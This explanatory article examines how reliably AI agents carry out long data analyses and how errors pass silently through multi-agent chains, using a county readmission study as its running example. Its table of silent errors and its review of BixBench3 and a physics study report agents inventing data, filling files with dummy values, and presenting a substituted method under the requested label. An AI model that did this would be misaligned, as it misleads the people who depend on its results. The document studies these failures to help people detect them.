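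METR estimates a 50% time horizon of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, which is wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving METR little basis for estimating its upper limit. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data file as of October 2026, puts the same model's 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. A constant hazard would predict an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, and a Weibull model with $k=0.6$ would predict about an hour and 50 minutes. The measured value is closer to the Weibull prediction, but both horizons are too uncertain for this to be strong evidence.

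When METR added a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse at work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the results useful. Deciding what the county should estimate requires similar judgement, so a horizon from automatically scored coding tasks may overstate the agent's ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes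 a broader version of this criticism, citing internal data from OpenAI and Google that show much shorter horizons on real work.

The human times used to measure horizons are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change how quickly they double. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A Weibull curve with a single $k$ cannot reproduce that flat stretch, which is another reason to distrust the curve's value at 37 seconds.

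### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Ord's title describes a hazard that declines "as a task goes on", but METR's data compare success on some tasks with success on other, longer ones, rather than tracking the hazard within each task. The combined figures could show the hazard falling even if it stayed constant within every task.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a constant 0.1% chance of error at each step, and half are hard, with a constant 10% chance. After 50 steps, 95% of the runs on easy tasks and 0.5% of those on hard tasks are still free of errors, which is 48% of all runs. Applying the average error rate of about 5% at every step would predict that only 7% of runs are free of errors.

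| Steps completed | Runs with no error so far | Share of those on easy tasks | Chance of error at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 67% | 74% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 55% | 89% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 48% | 99% | 0.15% |

The error rate in the last column falls by a factor of more than 30 because the hard tasks drop out, not because any agent becomes less error-prone. In a footnote to his 2025 paper, Ord noted that each task could have a constant hazard even if the whole collection appeared to have a falling one. The same might be true of the human curve, which combines people of different ability.

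METR has direct evidence that tasks of similar length differ this much. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For most of these tasks, the 50% reflected the mix of tasks METR chose more than the agent's chance of success on any one of them.

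The mixture of easy and hard tasks also resolves the apparent conflict with the annotated runs. Rahman and colleagues compared steps that followed a mistake with steps that did not, whereas a hazard rate covers only runs that have not yet failed. A mistake suggests that the task is hard and that more mistakes are likely, while a long clean run suggests that the task is easy. Self-conditioning can add to the clustering of mistakes without changing the hazard of clean runs, because those runs contain no errors for the model to imitate.

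The hazard does not always fall, however. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks, with more than 23,000 runs in total. Average success dropped from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. The decline depended strongly on the kind of work. A score that gives credit for partly finished tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for code editing, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. One reason is that the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to the number of steps a model needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

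Khanal and colleagues argue that reliability falls faster than the product rule predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. Treating a long task as four short ones predicts a success rate of $0.758^4$, or 33%, but the model succeeded on only 22% of long tasks. They attribute the gap to correlated errors, since an agent that has formed a wrong hypothesis tends to persist in it. That explanation is weak because the product rule already counts a task as failed if any part fails, so persisting in an error cannot lower the success rate further. A simpler possibility is that long tasks contain more than four times as much work. If they contained 5.4 times as much, the rule would predict 22%. DeepSeek V3 did better than the same formula predicts, succeeding on 85% of long tasks instead of 74%. The study is good evidence that longer tasks fail more often, but it does not establish that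 the error rate rises within a run.

For the county, the mixture matters more than the exact value of $k$. An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks as long as the county's analysis might get this one right almost every time, or almost never. If the hospitals' codebook is clear and the patient numbers match, the 73% is probably too pessimistic. If the codebook is ambiguous and the agent consistently misreads it, the chance of a correct recommendation could be close to zero, and the county couldn't learn this from an average over other people's tasks.

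## Programs that run and give the wrong answer

If the county's agent misreads the hospitals' codebook, its programs will probably still finish without an error message. A Python interpreter stops when it can't carry out an instruction, for example because a file doesn't exist or a column name is misspelled, but it can't compare the result with what the county asked.

Fixing a crash can create a silent error. Suppose the cleaning program reads dates as month first, but one hospital writes the day first, so the program crashes at 25/03/2025. The agent can stop the crash by having the program leave unreadable dates blank. If a later line drops records with blank dates, the analysis loses every patient that hospital discharged after the 12th of any month. Most of the hospital's remaining dates are wrong, because the program reads 5 March as 3 May.

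### A join that counts patients twice

Suppose the county has a table of 10,000 patients with one row each, and 1,500 of them (15%) returned to hospital. A program joins this table to the visits log by patient number and keeps every patient, visited or not. The agent assumes that the log also has one row per patient, but 1,000 patients appear in it twice, and 400 of those returned to hospital. A join produces a row for every match, so each of these patients comes out twice:

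$$\frac{1{,}500+400}{10{,}000+1{,}000}=\frac{1{,}900}{11{,}000}\approx 17.3\%$$

The program raises no error because a join can validly return several rows per patient. An analyst who wanted one row per course of visits would write the same join.

The rate rises because patients who return to hospital are more likely to be duplicated, since they may get a second course of visits afterwards and so a second row in the log. If only 150 of the 1,000 duplicated patients had returned to hospital, the joined table would give 1,650 out of 11,000. That is 15%, the same as without the duplicates, so the error would not show in the rate.

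The join distorts the comparison between visited and unvisited patients more than it distorts the overall rate. Suppose nurses visited 3,000 patients and 450 of them returned to hospital, which is 15%, the same rate as among the 7,000 unvisited patients. After the join, the visited group has 4,000 rows and 850 readmissions, or 21%, while the unvisited group stays at 15%. The visits now seem to raise readmissions by six percentage points, although the two groups had equal rates before the join.

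One line after the join would catch the mistake:

```python
assert len(joined) == len(patients)
```

`len` counts the rows in a table, and `assert` stops the program if the statement after it is false. Since 11,000 does not equal 10,000, the program crashes and the agent gets an error message it can act on. The line works because it adds a requirement missing from the join, that each patient should appear once.

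The same line would miss the earlier faulty join, which lost leading zeros, because that join still returns every patient exactly once. To catch this error, the program would have to count the patients with visits before and after the join.

Agents can't be relied on to make such checks unprompted, and a missing check is easy to overlook when the program runs. In *AgenticDataBench*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a model score the skills that agents applied in 344 data-science tasks. In tasks about social networks, checking the result of a merge (or join) was one of the two weakest skills, with a score of 0.27 out of 1. This result covers only one subject area and relies on one model's judgement.

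### Wrong files, lost rows and invented data

Joins are only one source of silent errors. The table gives some others that could affect the county.

| Error | How it could happen | What the county would see |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong file | The agent opens last year's discharge records | A full set of results for the wrong year |
| Wrong filter | The program keeps stays marked "unplanned", but one hospital writes "emergency" | An unusually low readmission rate at that hospital |
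| Wrong unit | One hospital records length of stay in hours, the others in days | An estimate that treats a three-day stay as 72 days |
| Dropped rows | A statistical routine leaves out every patient with no recorded diagnosis | An estimate for a smaller, different group |
| Substituted method | A statistics package fails to install, so the agent compares raw averages | An unadjusted number under the heading "adjusted effect" |
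| Invented data | The visits log fails to load, so the agent makes up a small table to keep going | A complete report about imaginary visits |

The last two tend to start when the agent can't do what the county asked, so it does something else that lets the program finish. Competent analysts also choose different methods when none is specified, but here the instructions named one and the agent didn't use it.

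*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) looked for such failures in long biology analyses. It gave 13 models the raw data from 20 published studies, told them which methods to use, and asked them to recreate 138 of the studies' result files. Attempts took 6.8 hours on average. The best model, GPT 5.6 Sol, reproduced about 48% of the files closely enough to preserve their main biological meaning.

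GPT 5.5 then reviewed a condensed record of each attempt and assigned up to ten failure tags, for which it had to cite evidence. One tag is for agents that used a materially different method from the one in the instructions, and another is for agents that used the right method with the wrong settings. Others cover analyses of fewer samples than the task required and files filled with dummy or formulaic values. The three best models each received between 31 and 51 tags over their 20 attempts, and the two worst each received between 102 and 117.

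Placeholder values and incomplete data were unusually common in the lowest-scoring attempts. Wrong settings were unusually rare in those attempts, probably because settings only matter once an attempt is well into the analysis. The errors in more successful attempts may therefore be harder to spot, since a wrong setting still produces a real result from real data, while a file of dummy values can look odd to a biologist.

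*BixBench3* gives the frequency of each tag only relative to the others, but an older experiment has counts for invented data. Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the code for three stages of a particle-physics analysis, with 219 trials per stage. Of the 175 failures, 23 involved dummy data. In another 41, the program set every weight in the data to zero, and in 28 the code ran but did not follow the instructions as intended. The researchers found these failures by comparing each output with a reference solution, but the county has no reference solution.

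### How often errors stay silent

The best count of silent errors in data analysis comes from Yan and colleagues' audit of DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly has a model check its plans and results. They ran it on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero as the underlying model. Of these tasks, 104 came from KramaBench, which uses mixed collections of files on subjects from archaeology to wildfires; 500 from DA-Code, which covers data cleaning, machine learning and exploratory analysis; and 450 from DABStep, which uses financial data.

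DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of these (69.8%), it returned a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure. All 405 results had passed its built-in checks.

For someone who receives a finished report, the relevant figure is the share of delivered results that are wrong, which leaves out the 84 tasks where DS-STAR delivered nothing. Of the about 970 results it did deliver, 41.8% were silent errors. The most common kind, at 17.6% of delivered results, was a wrong scope or selection, such as the wrong subset of the records. Wrong transformations, which include faulty joins, accounted for 12.4%.

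Yan and colleagues then tested the same model in RADAR, their system for comparing an agent's declared operations with the data. Suppose a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", and the agent writes a filter for "United States". An ordinary database would run the filter and return an empty table. RADAR rejects the filter and shows the agent the values that exist, but only after the agent has listed every distinct value in the column, because a value missing from a five-row preview could still appear elsewhere in the column.

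RADAR also has a rule for joins. An agent without it had to put two top-five rankings side by side, but joined them without specifying which rows matched and produced a tidy table of all 25 combinations. RADAR blocks such a join and requires a matching condition. The county's join has one, the patient number, so this rule would let it pass. RADAR would still record that the result had 11,000 rows, and the agent might notice the error from that count.

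| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors in 1,054 tasks | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks with nothing delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors among delivered results | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |

The last two rows are also shares of delivered results. RADAR removed more than two thirds of the transformation errors but only about a tenth of the errors in scope or selection, as one would expect, since software can compare a filter with a column but can't work out whether the county meant to include patients who have since moved away. When the researchers switched off the checks and the repairs that depend on them, silent errors rose from 289 to 377, so these features account for much of the improvement.

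These numbers warrant caution because the team that built RADAR also did the audit and doesn't explain in its paper who or what sorted the errors into kinds. The audit covers only results with a score of zero, so it leaves out any that were partly wrong. The silent-error counts come from one model, although the researchers also ran KramaBench with GPT-5.6 Luna. On this benchmark, changing the software around the model helped much more than changing the model. Switching to Luna raised DS-STAR's score only from 0.484 to 0.530, while RADAR scored 0.738 with Luna.

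### Finding the data and analysing it

An agent can go wrong before it writes any analysis, by choosing the wrong file. *CODA-BENCH* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,009 questions based on Kaggle, a website where people share datasets and the programs they wrote to analyse them. Each agent received a question, such as which genres were most common among TV shows, and a file system averaging 980 files. Most of the files were irrelevant but came from related datasets, so their names and contents could easily mislead the agent.

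The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, found exactly the right files in 83.0% of tasks and gave the right answer in 61.1%. In at least a fifth of the tasks, it found the right files but gave the wrong answer. On a harder subset of 119 questions, another GPT-5.5 agent answered 44.5% correctly when it had to search for the files and 68.9% when the researchers told it where the files were.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 200 failures by hand to find the stage at which each went wrong. GPT-5.5 failed most often because its analysis code was faulty (44.0% of failures), followed by not finding the data (33.0%). Kimi-K2.6, a weaker model in the same agent software, failed most often because it didn't find the data (40.7%), followed by faulty analysis code (34.7%). The researchers conclude that errors shift towards analytical reasoning as models get stronger.

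GPT-5.5 also failed less often, in 40.3% of tasks compared with 56.2%, so these shares alone don't show how often each kind of failure occurred across all tasks. Multiplying each share by the model's failure rate gives a rough estimate.

| Where the run went wrong | GPT-5.5 | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the data | 13% | 23% |
| Understanding the question or data | 7% | 7% |
| Analysis code | 18% | 20% |
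| Crashes, timeouts and missing software | 3% | 7% |
| All failures | 40% | 56% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.5's advantage comes from finding the right files and avoiding crashes. The two models misunderstood the task about equally often, and their rates of faulty analysis code were close. A comparison of two models on a small sample can't establish what happens from one release to the next, but it suggests that a model can become noticeably better at visible parts of the work while its analytical errors barely decrease. The county can give its agent the right files, but the agent could still misunderstand the task or write faulty analysis code.

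### One wrong table, many wrong answers

A silent error early in an analysis can make every result that depends on it wrong. If the county keeps using the table with 11,000 rows, its readmission rates by hospital, diagnosis and age group may all be wrong, even if the code that calculates each one is correct.

In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied analyses in which this can happen. They turned Kaggle programs into 68 long sessions with 2,225 requests in total, many of which depended on much earlier results. In a 36-request analysis of film markets for Netflix, for example, the agent first scores the markets and later applies a penalty to some of them. To answer request 24, it must then use the scores from request 12, before the penalty.

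Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average accuracy of the five models, at 48.45%. GPT-5.4 reached 43.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.6%, Kimi-K2.6 39.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 32.0%. Average accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a session, partly because later questions are harder. Requests to undo or combine earlier work, for example, can only come after that work.

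Xu and colleagues used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to sort the wrong answers by cause, and people checked a sample (kappa 0.75). Problems specific to long sessions accounted for between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi-K2.6) of failures. The most common were what the researchers call cascade errors, in which the agent handled the current request correctly but used a wrong result from an earlier one. Forgetting earlier information was less common.

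When errors cascade, one mistake can count many times. If an agent makes an error at request 5 of a 33-request session and every later request depends on it, the agent gets 29 answers wrong. The county therefore can't use the 48% as the per-step success rate in the product rule, which is the chance of getting a step right when its inputs were right.

The agents also did less work per request as a session went on, using about four fewer steps by the end, which left fewer opportunities to notice an old mistake. Xu and colleagues also tried deleting all the stored tables and variables partway through a session, so the agent had to rebuild them from the conversation. This slightly helped sessions that had gone badly without the reset and substantially hurt those that had gone well. The researchers suggest that a reset removes corrupted results but also good ones. That is plausible, but chance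 could produce part of the same pattern. They sorted sessions by their accuracy without a reset, then measured the effect of the reset on the same requests, so unlucky sessions would tend to improve on a second attempt and lucky ones to get worse.

The biology studies in *BixBench3* show a less regular effect of depth. Averaged across models, 30% of files made directly from the raw data passed, compared with 44% of files one step further on and 24% of files two or more steps further on. Accumulating errors alone can't explain why the middle group had the highest pass rate. The three groups contain different kinds of files, so some of the variation probably comes from how hard each file is to make or how strictly it is graded.

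An invalid intermediate result doesn't always reach the final report. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) describes an audit in which experts read reports from agents that had reached a point where the evidence was invalid and the analysis should not have gone ahead. The reports relied on the invalid evidence at an estimated 47% of these points (interval 31% to 61%). The sample included 32 cases in which the agent had taken the wrong route at such a point. In 17 of them, the report contained a forbidden conclusion or recommended a disqualified action. In the other 15, it left out the invalid figure or used an acceptable substitute. A bad number in the county's working files would therefore be a serious warning, but someone would still have to check whether the recommendation relied on it.

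### Newer models and faulty answer keys

The newest OpenAI model tested in *LongDS-Bench* is GPT-5.4, and in *CODA-BENCH* it is GPT-5.5. *BixBench3*, from August 2026, has more recent results, including scores for GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. GPT 5.6 Sol scored only about 0.04 higher than GPT 5.5, a small difference for a test with 20 tasks. Edison Scientific, the company behind *BixBench3*, plans to add new models to its public results as they come out.

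All these scores also depend on the reference answers being right. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists faults that can occur in a benchmark's own solutions, including wrong logic and wrong data handling, the same mistakes that agents make. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database-query tasks in which correcting the questions and reference queries changed the ranking of the methods.

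Faults in a benchmark can make agents look worse than they are. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) reports this for a benchmark of data-engineering tasks, after an engineer sorted 660 columns of output by whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Several annotators agreed closely on how to sort a sample of 50 columns (kappa 0.851). The audit covered only tasks that one agent had failed, so it could find correct answers that the benchmark had marked wrong, but it would have missed wrong answers in tasks the agent had passed. Weak tests can hide such errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* cites a study of software tasks that found that tests had accepted some incorrect repairs.

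*CODA-BENCH* and *LongDS-Bench* both checked their reference answers. Zhang and colleagues reran the code behind each answer and had people review the questions, which removed 144 of 1,153 tasks. Rerunning the code confirms that the original Kaggle program produces the reference answer, but not that the answer is right. If the program counted some rows twice in a join, the benchmark could mark an agent's correct answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues also had models rewrite the easier questions to make them harder, so the agent that scored 61.1% would probably do better on ordinary questions.

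Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark inherits any errors in the published studies. Its grading can also count a formatting mistake as a scientific one. Claude Opus 5 ranked seventh, with a score of 0.41, largely because it broke the formatting rules in three tasks, for instance by changing column names specified in the instructions. Without those tasks, it scored 0.455, almost the same as GPT 5.6 Sol's 0.458. Changing a column name is still a failure if the next program needs the original name, but it is weak evidence of whether the model understood the biology.

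The DS-STAR audit has the same weakness, since a faulty reference answer would make a correct result look like a silent error. But even if a quarter of the 405 silent errors were really benchmark mistakes, about 31% of the results DS-STAR delivered would still have been wrong without any warning.

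## What is lost when one step hands its result to the next

A handoff, in which one step or agent passes its result to the next, usually carries much less information than the first step had. For example, a wrong table can mislead later steps even if the step that made it gave a clear warning, because the warning may be in a log or message that no later step receives.

| What the next step receives | What the handoff often leaves out |
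|---|---|
| A file | Where it came from, and which other files the agent rejected |
| A table | Why some cells are blank, and which rows the agent removed |
| A number | Which group it describes, and how uncertain it is |
| A prose summary | The exact values, and any problem that seemed minor |

### How "about 60% of notes" disappears

Suppose 1,500 of the county's 10,000 patients returned to hospital, and a subagent reads the discharge note for each return. It marks 720 returns as unplanned and 180 as planned. The other 600 notes are too short to classify, so it leaves those labels blank and tells the lead agent that about 60% of notes could be labelled.

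The next program joins the labels to the patient records. It receives the table but not the message. One step later, the estimating program counts the patients marked "unplanned" and divides by the total:

$$\frac{720}{10{,}000} = 7.2\%$$

The report then gives the share of patients with an unplanned readmission as 7.2%. If all 600 unlabelled returns were also unplanned, it would be 13.2%. The county therefore mistakes the lowest possible rate for the measured one, even though no program crashed and the labelling agent reported the problem.

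The county could prevent this by recording the warning in the table itself, using a required third label, "could not classify", and making every later program report how many patients have it.

Thin evidence can turn into a confident estimate in the same way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that had to produce a probability. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found anything substantial, and the chain gave a confident figure. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

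### The hallucination snowball

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed wrong numbers through a chain of four agents. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a short report, and a reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each agent after the first works from the previous agent's text, and the reviewer never sees the filings.

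In Singh and Pawar's example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the result as sound reasoning. To measure how often this happens, they planted 346 errors in the researcher's answers to 140 questions, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

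One model of how errors spread has four states: a raw fact, a derived calculation, a narrative, and an "invisible" error in an approved report. It is a Markov process, so an error's chance of reaching the next state depends only on its current state. The researchers estimated these chances by comparing the numbers in the text with the correct values at each handoff.

| Handoff | Form of the error | Share the check missed |
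|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | Raw fact | 24.6% |
| Analyst to writer | Derived calculation | 48.3% |
| Writer to reviewer | Narrative | 89.3% |

A checker can compare the $71.2 billion directly with the filing, but has to redo the calculation to test the 8.3%. A sentence about cost pressure may contain no number to check. Singh and Pawar therefore recommend putting the first check between the researcher and the analyst, before the analyst calculates with the figures.

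Multiplying the three rates predicts that 10.6% of errors will survive all the checks, but 16.2% did. The formula also overstates how much the later checks add. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. Among errors that got past the first check, the other two caught only about 6%, whereas the formula predicts 57%. Errors that one check misses tend to be missed by the others too, for example because a number appears in the text in different units. This strengthens the advice to check early and makes the multiplication less reliable.

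The paper's comparison with a late check is less convincing. With no checks, 60.7% of the planted errors survived to the final report, and a check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%. But the end check could only flag errors, while the checks at the handoffs also passed corrections to the next agent, so the experiment changed both the timing of the check and what it could do. A late check could do much better if the county sent flagged reports back for correction.

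All these checks also had access to the correct values, which the county doesn't have. But it has the source files, so a check after the labelling step could compare the number of labels with the number of notes. The chains ran on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both small or old by late 2026, so the exact rates probably don't apply to a newer agent.

Judging reports by how well they read could favor a fluent report built on a false number. A model rated the reports for internal consistency on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave 3.93 to those from the chain with three checks and 4.44 to those from the chain checked only at the end. In about a third of the cases the checks caught, the next agent removed the false number without replacing it with the right one, which left a gap.

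### Predicting how far an error will travel

The snowball model covers only a straight chain. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), a method that also covers other arrangements.

REPA runs the same question through the same agents twice, once normally and once with a planted error. Another model compares the two runs and scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output changed. Repeating this on many questions gives an estimate of how strongly each agent responds. Copying a false statement counts as a strong response and ignoring it as a weak one. REPA then combines the agents' estimates along the routes that messages take.

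With only one kind of error, the calculation is simple. Suppose the county's cleaning agent lets through 0.9 of a planted error, the labelling agent lets through 0.5 of what it receives, and the writing agent lets through 0.8 of that. The predicted change in the report is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. If the writing agent also receives the cleaned table directly, and 0.3 of the error gets through by that route, the second route adds 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27:

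$$\hat{y} = 0.36 + 0.27 = 0.63$$

These numbers measure the size of a change in the text, not the probability of a wrong answer. The real method uses matrices because it tracks four kinds of error, and one kind can turn into another. For instance, a factual error in an agent's input might lead the agent to write something irrelevant to the task.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models in six arrangements, using questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They ranked the experimental conditions by how strongly the planted error affected the final output, and compared this ranking with REPA's prediction. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 means the same order. A regression that predicted the final output directly from the planted error, ignoring the agents in between, reached 0.47.

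REPA predicted the size of the effect barely better than the regression did, with an average error of about 0.23 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25. It can help a developer choose the less vulnerable of two designs, but the county can't use it to estimate how wrong its report is likely to be. It also requires a measurement of the original error, which the county won't have for a mistake it hasn't noticed.

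The scores are another weakness. Yu and colleagues compared their scoring model with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, and agreement was good for factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect) but weaker for hallucinations (0.60). They acknowledge that this comparison does not validate the older scoring procedure they used for the main predictions.

### When later agents remove an error

The same experiments suggest that many errors disappear before they reach the final answer. When the researchers planted a factual error in a single agent's input, the accuracy of the final answers fell by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When they planted it in the input that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. A wrong codebook or patient table is therefore much more dangerous for the county than a mistake in one subagent's instructions, because every agent that reads the codebook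 or table starts from the same error.

Some errors also disappeared from Singh and Pawar's chain without any check. About 39% of the planted numbers were missing from the final reports, perhaps because the reports didn't need them. Singh and Pawar seem to have searched only for the planted number itself, so a report that left out the $71.2 billion but kept the 8.3% rise might have been counted as error-free.

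*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of agents on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. It scored how far the claims in each answer lacked support from reference facts. In chains of three agents, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later agents seem to have removed unsupported claims without making the answers more correct.

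Each agent in these chains received the original question and all the earlier answers, whereas agents in the snowball experiment had to rely on the previous agent's text. That may explain part of the difference, but the tasks and scores also differ, and none of these experiments varied only the amount of information passed on. Giving later agents the original material still seems sensible, because an agent can't check a claim against a file it never receives. However, the agent then also receives more of the earlier agents' mistakes, which can make it more likely to err.

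### How teams of agents fail

Developers can connect agents in a chain, have several answer the same question and vote, put a lead agent in charge, or let agents debate. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways these systems go wrong. Six experts read 150 transcripts, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 kinds of failure, which form a classification called MAST. A model then applied MAST to 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators (kappa 0.77). The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks.

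The 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. In one transcript, an agent that handled a phone application had the required username format but didn't pass it to its supervisor. The supervisor didn't request it, and the two repeatedly failed to log in.

Such cases were rare, however. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists withheld information as 0.8% of failures and ignoring another agent's input as 1.9%, compared with 15.7% for repeating a step. It attributes these percentages to its own runs, but they match those of Cemri and colleagues wherever both papers give a figure, so they probably come from the same data. These low shares are evidence against the idea that most team failures come from lost messages, but withheld information may be undercounted, because an annotator can recognise a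 missing warning only if the transcript shows there was something to warn about.

MAST also comes from teams whose agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private context, and adds failures that have no counterpart in MAST, such as one agent not discovering what another can do. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers failures that arise as agents deliberate, but only in runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often agents lose information and still get the answer right.

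Cemri and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. But some of the faults came from how the systems were designed. In ChatDev, a simulated software company made of agents, one agent could end a discussion without the agreement of the agent playing the chief executive. Giving the chief executive the final say raised task success by 9.4% with the same model.

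### Which arrangement works best

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total computing budget. The table gives average success on two of the benchmarks and a measure called error amplification.

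| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Crafting items in Minecraft | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 35% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, answers simply combined | 55% | 17% | 17.2 |
| Lead agent with subagents | 63% | 28% | 4.4 |
| Debate | 61% | 33% | 7.8 |
| Lead agent, with messages between subagents | 60% | 35% | 5.1 |

Every kind of team of agents beat the single agent at financial analysis and lost to it in Minecraft. The financial questions divide naturally, so one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few actions in a fixed order, but the lead agent assigned one subagent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, although only the third was needed. Across all six benchmarks, teams did about as well as single agents on average (a change of −0.3%), but the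 differences between tasks were very large.

Kim and colleagues estimated the figure of 17.2 for independent agents from the text of the transcripts, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Teams gave only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many wrong answers as single agents, not 17 times as many. In their statistical model, error amplification did not significantly predict success once they accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency (p = 0.658). They attribute the 17.2 to unchecked propagation, but independent agents exchange no messages, so one agent can't have passed its error to another.

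Yu and colleagues tested a plain chain and a vote, which Kim and colleagues did not. The error in the shared input harmed all six of the arrangements they tested, and with their largest model each lost between 21 and 33 percentage points. A vote offers little protection when all the voters have read the same wrong table. In a debate, criticism from other agents can suppress a correct minority view, as happened in one case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*.

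Most of the county's analysis is more like the Minecraft task than the financial one, because each step needs the previous step's result. Labelling the notes is the exception, since each note can go to a different subagent.

### Two tests of splitting the work

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, split up a data analysis much like the county's. The task was to combine 12 yearly files of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, identify people who had been reappointed, calculate yearly rates, fit a regression and draw a chart. In one version, the model wrote a single program for all five steps. In the other, it wrote five programs in response to five successive prompts, and each program after the first needed the previous one's output file.

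Across six models and 480 attempts, a single program that did all five steps tended to finish more often than a chain of five programs. The gap was largest for Gemini Flash 3, where all of the single programs finished and none of the chains did. Its chains all stopped at the second program because of a mishandled file path. A single program can keep a table in memory between steps, but separate programs have to use the same name and location for every file they share.

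The 0% is much less alarming than it looks, because the models could not see the error message and try again, as an ordinary agent can, and the experiment used only one dataset and one task. Most importantly, the comparison measures whether the programs finished, not whether their answers were right. None of the finished chains produced a statistically significant regression result, which agrees with the human analysis, but a few of the single programs did. Splitting the work made a visible failure more likely but showed no sign of making the finished analyses worse.

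Format requirements can break a handoff in the same visible way. *MASLab* (2025) found that format errors caused 53% and 57% of one multi-agent method's failures on two sets of test questions. The method ran on Qwen 2.5 14B, a small, old model, and newer models follow format instructions more reliably.

In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) compared three ways to turn an English question about a program's code into a query for Joern, a code-analysis tool. The model could write the query itself, fill in a fixed form that an ordinary program turned into a query, or act as an agent that called several tools one after another before writing an answer. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the form gave the right result in 58.3% of trials, the direct query in 43.3% and the agent in 25.0%. The agent used about eight times as much text as the form approach.

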